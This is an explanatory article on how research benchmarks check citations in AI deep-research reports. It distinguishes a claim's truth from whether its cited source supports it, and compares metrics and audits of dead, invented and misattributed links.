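# Correct Answers with Wrong Citations, and the Reverse, in AI Research Reports

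## Truth and source support are separate properties of a claim

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists Google's Gemini Deep Research, from late 2024, and OpenAI's Deep Research, from February 2025, among the main commercial ones. A single report may contain dozens of factual claims, most with a link, and its readers have to decide which to believe.

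A claim (a checkable statement, usually one sentence or part of one) can be false, or the page it links to can fail to support it. Either problem can occur without the other. A report can link a true claim to an unrelated page, or link a false one to a page that makes the same mistake. Anyone judging a report, or benchmarking the agent that wrote it, therefore has to check both whether each claim is true and whether the linked page supports it.

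### How an agent comes to cite a page

In outline the machinery is simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with only three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. A fetch returns the text of one page. The agent keeps going until it has a pool of documents, D, and then a language model generates the report r from the user's question q and the pool:

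r = f(q, D)

Some agents divide this work among several models. For *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators examined a set-up in which a planner writes a plan, several researchers each write a one-page note, and a writer turns the notes into a report. Each note usually has its own numbered references, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in the next, and the writer has to combine them all into one list. The writer can easily keep the wording of a claim but give it the wrong source number.

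*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* grades the finished report on factual grounding, G(r, D), consistency across sources, C(r, D), and completeness, U(r, q). Grounding and consistency compare the report, r, with the documents the agent collected, D, and completeness compares it with the question, q. None of the three compares the report with the world, so a report can score perfectly on all of them and still be wrong if the collected documents share an error.

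### Correctness and grounding

A claim is correct if it is true and grounded if its cited source supports it, and it can have either property without the other. A claim is misgrounded if its citation points to a source that does not support it or does not exist, and ungrounded if it needs a citation and has none. A support check tests grounding by comparing the claim with the text of the cited source. A truth check tests correctness using a reference answer or evidence beyond the claim's own citation. Neither check establishes citation faithfulness, which is whether the agent relied on the source in making the claim or attached it afterwards.

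A citation is a claim that a page exists at a given address and contains what the sentence states, but not that the page is correct. It lets a reader confirm in a minute what may have taken hours to find. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests that users of knowledge-heavy applications often care more about being able to verify an answer than about correctness alone.

Suppose a report contains the sentence "The Vellan Dam opened in 1962" (the dam is invented), with a link to a local history page. In the table below, the sentence stays the same, and only the dam's actual opening date and the content of the page vary.

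| Dam really opened in | Year on the cited page | The claim is |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1962 | true and supported |
| 1962 | none (the page is about fishing rights) | true and unsupported |
| 1964 | 1962 | false and supported |
| 1964 | 1964 | false and unsupported |

A reader who clicks the link learns only whether the source supports the claim. The reader will accept the date if 1962 appears on the page, although nothing there shows whether the local historian got the year right. If the page is about fishing rights, the reader may well delete a true sentence.

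"Unsupported" also covers both claims that the cited page doesn't address and claims that it contradicts. Even a contradiction doesn't prove a claim false. If the dam had opened in 1962 and the historian had written 1964 by mistake, the report's date of 1962 would be correct even though its source contradicted it.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* calls the two mixed cases "correct but ungrounded" and "grounded but incorrect", and attributes the second to a source that is wrong or that the model misinterpreted. On the definitions above, only a wrong source fits the second case. If the model misreads an accurate source, that source does not support the claim, so the claim is both false and misgrounded.

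Truth and source support are still related. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) broke the answers of search-using chatbots into claims, looked for support in the pages each chatbot had cited or retrieved, and scored factuality separately. Across the study, at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages, and these scored lower for factuality, so support is some evidence of truth. But in ChatGPT's answers, a claim with the wrong link beside it was nearly as factual as one with the right link, provided the support existed somewhere in what ChatGPT had read. Claims supported by the citation right beside them scored 3.47 for factuality, compared with 3.35 for claims whose support was in another cited page and 3.33 for claims supported only by search results that ChatGPT never cited.

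### The legal study behind the vocabulary

The set of labels grounded, misgrounded and ungrounded comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study intended to test what vendors were telling lawyers about legal research tools. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant companies in the market, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations on the basis of this technique.

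The researchers first graded each answer as correct if it was accurate and relevant, incorrect if it contained even a minor false statement, or a refusal if the tool declined to answer or gave an irrelevant response. They then labeled each correct answer for groundedness. They give the example of asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of yes is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision on that question; misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning; and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

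From these labels they built three verdicts:

- An accurate answer is correct and grounded.
- An incomplete answer is either a refusal or correct but ungrounded.
- A hallucinated answer is either incorrect or misgrounded.

The definition of hallucination includes true answers with bad citations as well as false answers. Magesh and colleagues argue that a misgrounded answer does contain a falsehood, the claim that the source supports the statement. An ungrounded answer contains no such claim and only leaves out something the user needs. Magesh and colleagues also point out that LexisNexis's promise held only in the sense that its links led to real documents. By that standard, a tool that attached *Brown v. Board of Education* to every answer would also be free of hallucinations. A real case that does not support the point may be even more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer has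 to open, read and understand the case to catch the error.

Counting both false answers and true answers with bad citations as hallucinations seems right for a lawyer about to file a brief, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how much of a report is true. A hallucination rate of 17% could mean that 17% of answers were false, that 17% were true but had bad citations, or some mix of the two.

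The researchers publicly registered 202 queries before running the study: 80 on general legal research, 70 on points that depend on time or jurisdiction, 22 built on a false premise, and 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. Lawyers' questions often have no answer key that a machine could apply, so the team graded every answer by hand. A fourth evaluator, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first verdict 85.4% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77).

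In the peer-reviewed version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report hallucination rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI, 17% for Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. GPT-4, with no documents to consult, hallucinated on 43% of queries. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's rate largely by not answering. More than 60% of its responses were incomplete, while Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of queries. Length also affected the rates, because a single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination under this scheme, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

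These rates are out of date, though the study's definitions hold up better. The team collected the answers between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason.

The scheme needs some adjusting for research reports, because the graders judged groundedness only for correct answers, which leaves no place for a claim that is false but supported. One of the study's examples comes close. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and cited a real, still valid case that describes *Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The researchers labeled the answer only "incorrect", but a checker who just compared it with the cited case would probably have passed it.

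Magesh and colleagues also use "grounded" in a lawyer's sense, under which a citation to an overruled case, or to one from the wrong jurisdiction, counts as misgrounded even if its text matches the claim. In computer science, the word usually refers only to whether the source's text supports the claim, and only this sense keeps grounding separate from truth. Magesh and colleagues' grading sheet also has a separate code, "fabricated", for sources that do not exist, whereas "misgrounded" as defined above includes those cases.

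### One false claim and two true ones

The mixed cases also occur in real reports. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had deep research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity write investment reports on 25 large US companies, then checked the citations.

One report claimed that in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The link goes to the regulator's own page on the case, where the timetable lists the closure on 3 November. The line that Haque and colleagues quote has no year, but the month is enough to show that the claim is wrong. The agent found the right page but got the date wrong. This page can be used to check both whether the claim is true and whether the source supports it, because it is the official record of the event, but most cited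 pages do not have that authority.

Another report valued the chip-software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion and cited a press release on PR Newswire. Other sources confirm the figure, but the link returned a 404 error. The researchers found no copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and concluded that it had never existed. Web archives have gaps, so a missing copy doesn't quite prove this, but either way readers can't use the link to check the figure.

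A third claim, that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, falls between these two. The cited article on Amazon's earnings exists but does not mention the share count, although other evidence supports the number.

All three claims fail a support check, but only the one about the UK investigation is false. If an editor deleted all three, the report would lose two true claims as well as the error. Checking only for truth would leave those two claims in place with their bad citations, one a dead link and the other an irrelevant one.

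### "Factuality" often means source support

A metric's name does not reliably show whether it measures truth or source support. Haque and colleagues report a "factuality rate" of 86.0% for OpenAI's agent and 53.2% for Grok's, on reports modelled on those of one investment research firm. For these agents, the rate is the share of claims that the cited sources support. The true claim about Amazon's shares therefore lowers the rate, while a false claim would raise it if the cited source contained the same error.

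The same researchers also report a factuality rate of 75.93% for the human analysts at that firm. Analysts' reports often lack citations, so a model checked whether each claim was true by searching the web for evidence. This rate and the 86.0% for OpenAI's agent measure different things, so they don't show that the agent was more factual than the analysts. Most of the analysts' shortfall consists of claims that the model could not verify. Only 4.72% of their claims were marked as errors, and several of those turned out to be matters of rounding or conflicting evidence.

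Other evaluations also describe source support in terms that can be mistaken for truth. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the pages were relevant, and whether the citations had "factual accuracy", meaning that the pages supported the claims attached to them. Every model was weakest on factual accuracy. A widely used framework called FACT likewise tests whether the content at a cited address supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives FACT results of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, which measure source support rather than the share of statements that are true.

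The term "correctness" is also ambiguous. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research sustainable finance, uses "citation correctness" to mean that the source entails the claim, which is grounding. The meaning of "faithfulness" varies too. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses "citation faithfulness" for whether an existing passage supports the claim, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness gap" for cases where a correct answer has citations that do not support it.

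Some benchmarks score truth and source support separately. DRACO, which draws 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, is one of them, and its best system scored only 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. For other benchmarks' scores, readers can check the method section to see what graders compared each claim with. If graders used the cited page, the score measures grounding, whatever the column is called.

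## Splitting a report into claims and matching them to citations

To check a report, someone must first split it into a list of claims, each matched with the pages cited to support it. Different rules for making this list can change the same report's score by 20 percentage points or more.

### Sentences or smaller claims

The simplest unit is the sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which introduced citation recall and citation precision, used this unit. Software can find sentences easily, and two evaluators will usually get the same list. But one sentence can hold several facts. Suppose a report states that the Vellan Dam (the invented dam from the earlier example) opened in 1962 and cost £4.8 million, and the cited page gives only the date. An evaluator grading the whole sentence could call it partly supported at best, while one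 who splits it into two claims can record that the date is supported and the cost is not.

Newer methods often have a language model do the splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, which gives the model each sentence with its neighbors and, optionally, the section headings. The model drops sentences with nothing to check and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the checkable part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses four steps: select the checkable content, rewrite it to stand alone, identify the relationships within it, and split it. Rewriting turns "It opened in 1962" into "The Vellan Dam opened in 1962". Identifying relationships matters because splitting can lose them. If a report says the dam's cost doubled because engineers misread a survey, sources might support both the doubled cost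 and the misread survey without supporting the claim that one caused the other.

Models also differ in how finely they split text into claims. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, human annotators found 7.22 claims per paragraph. GPT-5.2 extracted 7.91 in one setting, while GPT-5-mini, which the benchmark uses partly for its low cost, extracted 5.19. GPT-5-mini's claims still covered about 91% of the annotators' claims, so it seems to have combined several facts into one claim more often than it missed facts. Two benchmarks scoring the same report could therefore divide by quite different numbers of claims.

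### Which claims need a citation

Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt only things like a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. That works for short answers, where nearly every sentence states a fact, but a long report also has transitions, summaries and sums worked out from figures it has already cited.

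*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to decide whether an uncited claim needs a source. An uncited factual statement that needs a source gets a recall score of 0, and an uncited transition, summary or reasoning step gets a 1. An agent can therefore raise its average by writing more sentences that need no citation. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving those sentences out of the calculation.

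Han and colleagues sort claims into six types, A to F. Type A claims have their own citation, while types B and C have none but rely on a source cited elsewhere in the report. Types D to F are structural, internal or otherwise unverifiable, and the support check skips them. One of their type F examples is an uncited sentence stating that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. This is a factual claim, and it would count against the report under Liu and colleagues' rule. A support rate calculated only on types A to C doesn't fall when a report adds claims like this one.

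The sorting is also rough. In the setting the benchmark uses, GPT-5-mini scored 79 out of 100 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when separating types A to C from the rest.

### Which sentences a citation covers

A link at the end of a paragraph might cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and count only the citations inside a sentence. Under that rule, a report with one link per paragraph fails on most of its sentences, even if the links are good.

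Other evaluators read citations more generously. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) accepts support from sources cited within a set number of sentences on either side. Han and colleagues go by meaning instead of distance. A language model identifies R(s), the set of earlier sentences that sentence s depends on, and the sources to check are

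V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

where C(s) is the set of citations in s itself and r₁, r₂ and so on are the sentences in R(s). In their example, one sentence reports solar cells with efficiencies above 45% and cites a source. The next attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductors and cites nothing, so it inherits the first sentence's source.

When a claim inherits a citation, the judge checks the cited page, and the claim still fails if the page doesn't support it. A generous rule for inheriting citations leaves the reader to guess which link the evaluator meant.

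*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a collection of documents on its own and writes reports on what it finds. To evaluate the reports, a rule-based program searches the cited sources for every number in a sentence, table row or list item, and scores each number partly on where its source is cited. A number scores 1.0 if a source cited right there contains it. If there is no citation there, it scores 0.8 when a source cited elsewhere in the section contains it and 0.7 when only a source cited elsewhere in the report does. If there is a citation but only some other source contains the number, the score drops to 0.4 or 0.2. A wrong citation therefore lowers the score more than a missing one. Magesh and colleagues likewise ranked misgrounded legal answers as worse than ungrounded ones.

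A citation's position within a sentence also does little to show which claim it supports. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that when two Gemini models used several citations together, one put them all at the end of the sentence in 71% of cases and the other in 81%. The study therefore attaches all of the sentence's citations to every fact in it and checks each fact separately.

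### Citation recall and citation precision

With claims and citations matched, Liu and colleagues calculate two scores:

citation recall = claims fully supported by their cited sources / claims that need a citation

citation precision = (T_full + T_part) / N

N is the number of citations, and T_full is the number that fully support their claim. T_part is the number that support part of their claim, counted only when the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

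A report can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cited dozens of irrelevant pages after each sentence along with one that supported it, it would have high recall and very low precision, while a report with one good citation and fifty uncited claims would have perfect precision and almost no recall. When Liu and colleagues had people grade four search chatbots in early 2023, average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%.

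Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both scores with a model trained to judge whether one text entails another. Write φ(text, claim) = 1 if the text entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't. For a claim s with the set of citations C:

- Recall is 1 if φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that it doesn't support the claim alone and the other sources don't need it.
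- The precision of c is 1 if the claim's recall is 1 and c is not irrelevant.

A report's recall is the average over its claims, and its precision is the average over its citations. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with text and images, still uses these formulas.

Human and automatic measures of precision can give different scores. Suppose a claim has two halves, and sources A and B each support the first half while source C supports the second. Liu and colleagues would count all three citations, since each contributes and together they are enough, so precision would be 3/3. The automatic test would give 1/3, because it treats A as irrelevant when B and C suffice, and B as irrelevant when A and C suffice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic test overlooks partial support.

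### Several citations on one claim

Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that lists better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol among the health benefits of cycling. One cited page mentions only cardiovascular health and the other mentions only cholesterol, so a reader needs both pages to verify the whole sentence.

DeepResearch-ReportEval, the framework in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), would nonetheless give the cycling sentence no credit for full support, because it scores each source separately. Each pair of claim and source scores 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The report's two scores are the average over all pairs and the share of pairs that score 1. The cycling sentence's two pairs each score 0, so its share of full support is 0 out of 2.

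Jia and colleagues reuse the same judging prompt but keep only the best score for each claim, because they consider one supporting source enough. A claim with one good source and two poor ones therefore doesn't lose marks for the poor ones. This does not help the cycling sentence much, because even its best source supports it only partially.

Reading the sources together, as Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues do for recall, gives the sentence full support.

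Splitting the sentence first would let it pass under the best-source rule, because each half would have a source that fully supports it. If both citations were attached to both halves, judging every source alone would still fail two of the four pairs. But some claims can't be split. If a report says the Vellan Dam opened nine years before another dam, and cites one page for each opening date, neither page can establish the claim alone. Comparisons like this are a large part of what people want from a research report, and a rule that marks them down penalizes an agent for combining sources.

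The main argument against reading sources together is practical. In the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, participants could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, lacked the resources to have people read them all, so they judged only the first. They also noticed, informally, that GPT-4o's judgments were better when it was given one passage at a time. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again judged only the first passage. According to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a participant's account, the 2026 rules allow at most three citations per unit of the answer, with the strongest listed first.

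A reasonable compromise is to judge each source alone and read the sources together only if none supports the whole claim by itself. Most checks then stay short, and the cycling sentence and the dam comparison still pass.

### Credit for partial support

Upadhyay and colleagues give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Their example is a three-sentence answer with one sentence partly supported, one fully supported and one uncited, for a total weight of 1.5. Weighted precision divides this total by the two citations, which gives 0.75. Weighted recall divides it by all three sentences, which gives 0.5, because the uncited sentence counts as unsupported.

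DeepResearch-ReportEval scores full, partial and no support as 1, 0 and −1, which is equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0 after adding 1 and halving. The credit given for partial support can change a comparison between agents considerably. Fan and colleagues found full support for 71% of pairs in OpenAI's reports and 55% in Gemini's, but the average scores were 0.49 and 0.46, equivalent to 74.5% and 73% with half credit, which is nearly a tie. These figures imply that about 36% of Gemini's pairs were partially supported and 9% unsupported, compared with 7% and 22% for OpenAI. Whether Gemini's citations were worse therefore depends on how much credit partial support deserves.

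"Partial" also has more than one meaning. In the TREC evaluations, it means that the source supports only part of the sentence. The DeepResearch-ReportEval prompt also uses it when the source is too ambiguous for a clear judgment. Half credit is crude even under the first meaning, since a sentence with five facts gets 0.5 whether the source supports one of them or four. Splitting sentences into single facts removes most of these cases.

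Giving half credit for partial support can also widen the gap between graders. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, human judges and GPT-4o graded 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. The humans labeled 41% of the pairs as full support, and GPT-4o labeled 46%. GPT-4o also labeled more pairs as partial support, 2,421 compared with 1,652. Half credit for those pairs brings the human total to 53% and GPT-4o's to 64%, which widens the gap from 5 percentage points to 11.

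Some scales also give partial credit to uncited claims. Jia and colleagues score a supported claim 1, a partially supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.3, one whose source won't load 0.25 and an unsupported one 0. They reason that a missing citation or an unreachable page doesn't directly contradict the claim. But an agent could raise a claim's score from 0 to 0.3 by deleting a citation that doesn't support it. Under the TREC rules, deleting a claim's only citation leaves the claim with 0 for recall, though precision can still rise.

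### Scoring one report

Suppose a short report on the Vellan Dam makes ten claims. Two need no citation. One states which years the report covers, and the other gives a cost per meter calculated from figures the report has already cited. The other eight are facts about the dam. Six have one citation each, and two have none. The sources fully support four of the six cited claims. The fifth is that the dam supplies water and electricity, but its source mentions only water. The sixth links to a page about fishing rights, which doesn't support it at all.

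| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | 6/8 = 75% | How often does the report give a source where it needs one? |
| Citation recall | 4/8 = 50% | How many of the claims that need a source can a reader fully confirm from the cited pages? |
| Support among cited claims | 4/6 = 67% | When the report does cite something, how often does the source fully support the claim? |
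| The same, with half credit | 4.5/6 = 75% | Roughly how much of what the cited claims say is in their sources? |

Because each cited claim has exactly one citation, 4/6 is also the report's citation precision. Recall is coverage multiplied by the share of cited claims that their citations support: 6/8 × 4/6 = 4/8.

*DEEPRUBRIC* counts the two claims that need no citation as successes, which raises recall to 6/10, with no credit for the partial case. Jia and colleagues' weights give the two uncited factual claims 0.3 points each, so the eight factual claims earn 5.1 points out of 8, or 64%.

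Recall is the most useful of these numbers for deciding whether a report is checkable, and it is harder to inflate. If the agent deleted the two citations that don't fully support their claims, support among cited claims would rise from 67% to 100%, but recall would stay at 50%. Support among cited claims is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular link without opening it. If a benchmark publishes the underlying counts (here, eight claims needing a citation, six cited, four fully supported and one partly), readers can calculate whichever score they need.

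## Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

With every claim matched to its citations, a support check takes each pair of claim and page through four steps:

1. The page exists, or existed when the agent cited it.
2. It opens, so that a checker can read it.
3. It is about the topic of the claim.
4. It contains what the claim states.

Suppose a report cites a source for the claim that the Vellan Dam opened in 1962. The citation fails at step 1 if the web address is made up, at step 2 if the page is behind a paywall, at step 3 if the page is about fishing rights, and at step 4 if the page is a history of the dam that never gives an opening date.

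Software can do the first two steps by requesting the address. The other two require reading, which evaluators usually leave to an LLM judge because a benchmark can involve thousands of pairs. Most bad citations turn up at step 4, where judges are also least reliable.

### Invented and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* applied the first two steps to about 23,000 links that ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research queries. A program requested each address and, if it got an error or no connection, looked for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. The study counted the link as stale if there was a copy, because the page had once existed, and as invented if there was none.

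Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% of all links counted as invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of both, while OpenAI's Deep Research had 10.1% dead and 3.5% invented. Together, the two agents had 10.7% invented links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. The agents' combined figure mostly reflects Gemini, which produced almost three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary models.

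Whether a dead link has an archived copy can also hint at where the address came from. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy, as one would expect if the agent found them in a slightly outdated search index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had one, which suggests that these models sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them.

The study calls its rates lower bounds, partly because it ignored links that returned an "access denied" error. But it also counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, which raises the rates.

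Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a small tool that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and had them check their own citations while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

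Another 10% to 20% of links stayed unclassified, often because sites block automated visitors or charge for access. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A checker who counts every unreadable page as a bad citation will reject many good ones. It's better to report "could not check" as a separate number.

### Pages on the right topic that don't support the claim

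A working link is weak evidence of a good citation. *Cited but Not Verified* had 14 models write cited reports on 130 queries from two existing benchmarks. Each pair of claim and cited page got a 1 or a 0 for whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. LLM judges gave the last two scores. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
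|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always worked and led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so the gap between how often links are relevant and how often they support the claim matters more now than any one model's rate.

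The same study then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that the more pages a model has read, the more easily it attaches a fact to the wrong one. That's plausible, but part of the fall may come from the scoring method, which evaluates each source separately and allows one citation to cover a whole passage. If deeper searches lead an agent to write sentences that draw on several pages, or longer passages with a single citation, more claim-source pairs will fail even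 where a reader could verify the text.

There are other reasons to treat the percentages with caution. The support judge gives a 0 when the page contradicts or omits the claim, and also when the judge is uncertain, so uncertainty always counts against the agent. The relevance judge was given 5,000 characters of each page. The researchers don't state how much the support judge was given. If it had a similar limit, it would have failed claims taken from further down a long page. The researchers calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

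The samples may also be smaller than they look. The results table lists the share of queries on which each model produced a cited report, and values such as 83.3% and 16.7% are possible with 30 queries but not with 130. The paper also gives no citation counts for each tool-call limit, so GPT-5.4's sudden drop at 150 calls is less reliable than the general decline.

### Testing each statement against every source

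When a citation fails, the evidence may be missing altogether, or it may just be behind another link in the same report. To tell these apart, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, tested every statement in an answer against every source that the answer listed. They build two grids, each with a row per statement and a column per source. Grid C has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source. Grid S has a 1 wherever an LLM judge finds that the source supports the statement. Multiplying the grids cell by cell and adding up the cells gives two scores:

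citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

In one example, an answer makes seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7. The judge finds ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 4/10. If none of the listed sources supports a statement, rearranging the citations won't help.

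The researchers put 303 questions to public search and research tools, with results as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode did best among the research tools, with 79% citation accuracy and 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source. Perplexity's deep research mode had 58% citation accuracy, and 97.5% of its relevant statements were unsupported.

The two grids are well worth copying, but the ranking of the systems needs confirmation. For three of the seven systems in the results table, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although their definitions don't imply that they should. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the LLM judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at only 0.62. The researchers also left out roughly 15% of pages because their software couldn't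 read them.

### Two rates for Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all the claims, 4.1% contradicted or conflicted with the pages, and 7.0% were not addressed in the retrieved text (the sum differs from 11.0% because of rounding). Support for a claim was largely independent of its source's credibility, so choosing better websites would not fix the problem on its own.

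In early 2026, the AI company Oumi found a rate of unsupported claims three times as high for the same product. It found support for only 67% of 4,876 claims from 1,609 queries.

The two studies tested the same product with different methods. Xu and colleagues used whatever people were searching for, while Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. Xu and colleagues excluded Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other social media because their software couldn't read those pages reliably. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Oumi's data. Xu and colleagues collected the main text of each page, whereas Oumi extracted the fragment that the overview pointed to. Each of these differences could affect the rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

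Oumi also found that linked pages supported answers less often as accuracy improved. The Decoder reports that the pages failed to fully support 37% of correct answers when Google used Gemini 2 and 56% after the switch to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Errors in the answer key would distort Oumi's accuracy figures but would matter much less when checking whether a linked page supports a sentence.

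### How often judges notice a fault

All these rates depend on the judge. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judge models. They planted a single fault in a research report, or in the record of an agent's work, and had each judge score the original and the altered version. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rates were 47.5% for faults in reports, 45.7% for faults in reasoning and 54.5% for faults in tool use.

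A tie counts as a miss, and a judge that grades a whole report on a short scale can easily give both versions the same score, so these figures don't mean that judges do worse than a coin toss. The planted faults also included poor expression and off-topic passages, so the figures don't isolate support checking. They do show that an overall score can fail to reflect one bad claim.

Judges did better when they scored one passage of a report at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. They did not do better on faults that depend on the whole text, such as drifting away from the question. The improvement is a good reason to show the judge one claim at a time when checking whether a source supports it.

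### The right number with the wrong meaning

Even when checking one claim against one source, a judge can accept a page because it contains the right number. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, had GPT-4.1-mini produce 192 calculations from company reports and cite the location of each figure. In 27 of them, the result was correct but the citations didn't show that the figures were what the question required, such as the right measure for the right year. Comparing each quotation with the exact cited location caught all 27, but it also rejected 33 calculations whose citations were good.

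For a harder test, the researchers moved citations between table cells that contain the same number. One question divides Intel's cumulative return figure for 2010 (157) by the figure for a technology index (191). The index was also at 191 in 2011, so moving the citation one column over leaves the answer at 0.82 but points to the wrong year. A program that only looks for the number in the source, like the one Jia and colleagues use, can't tell the two cells apart.

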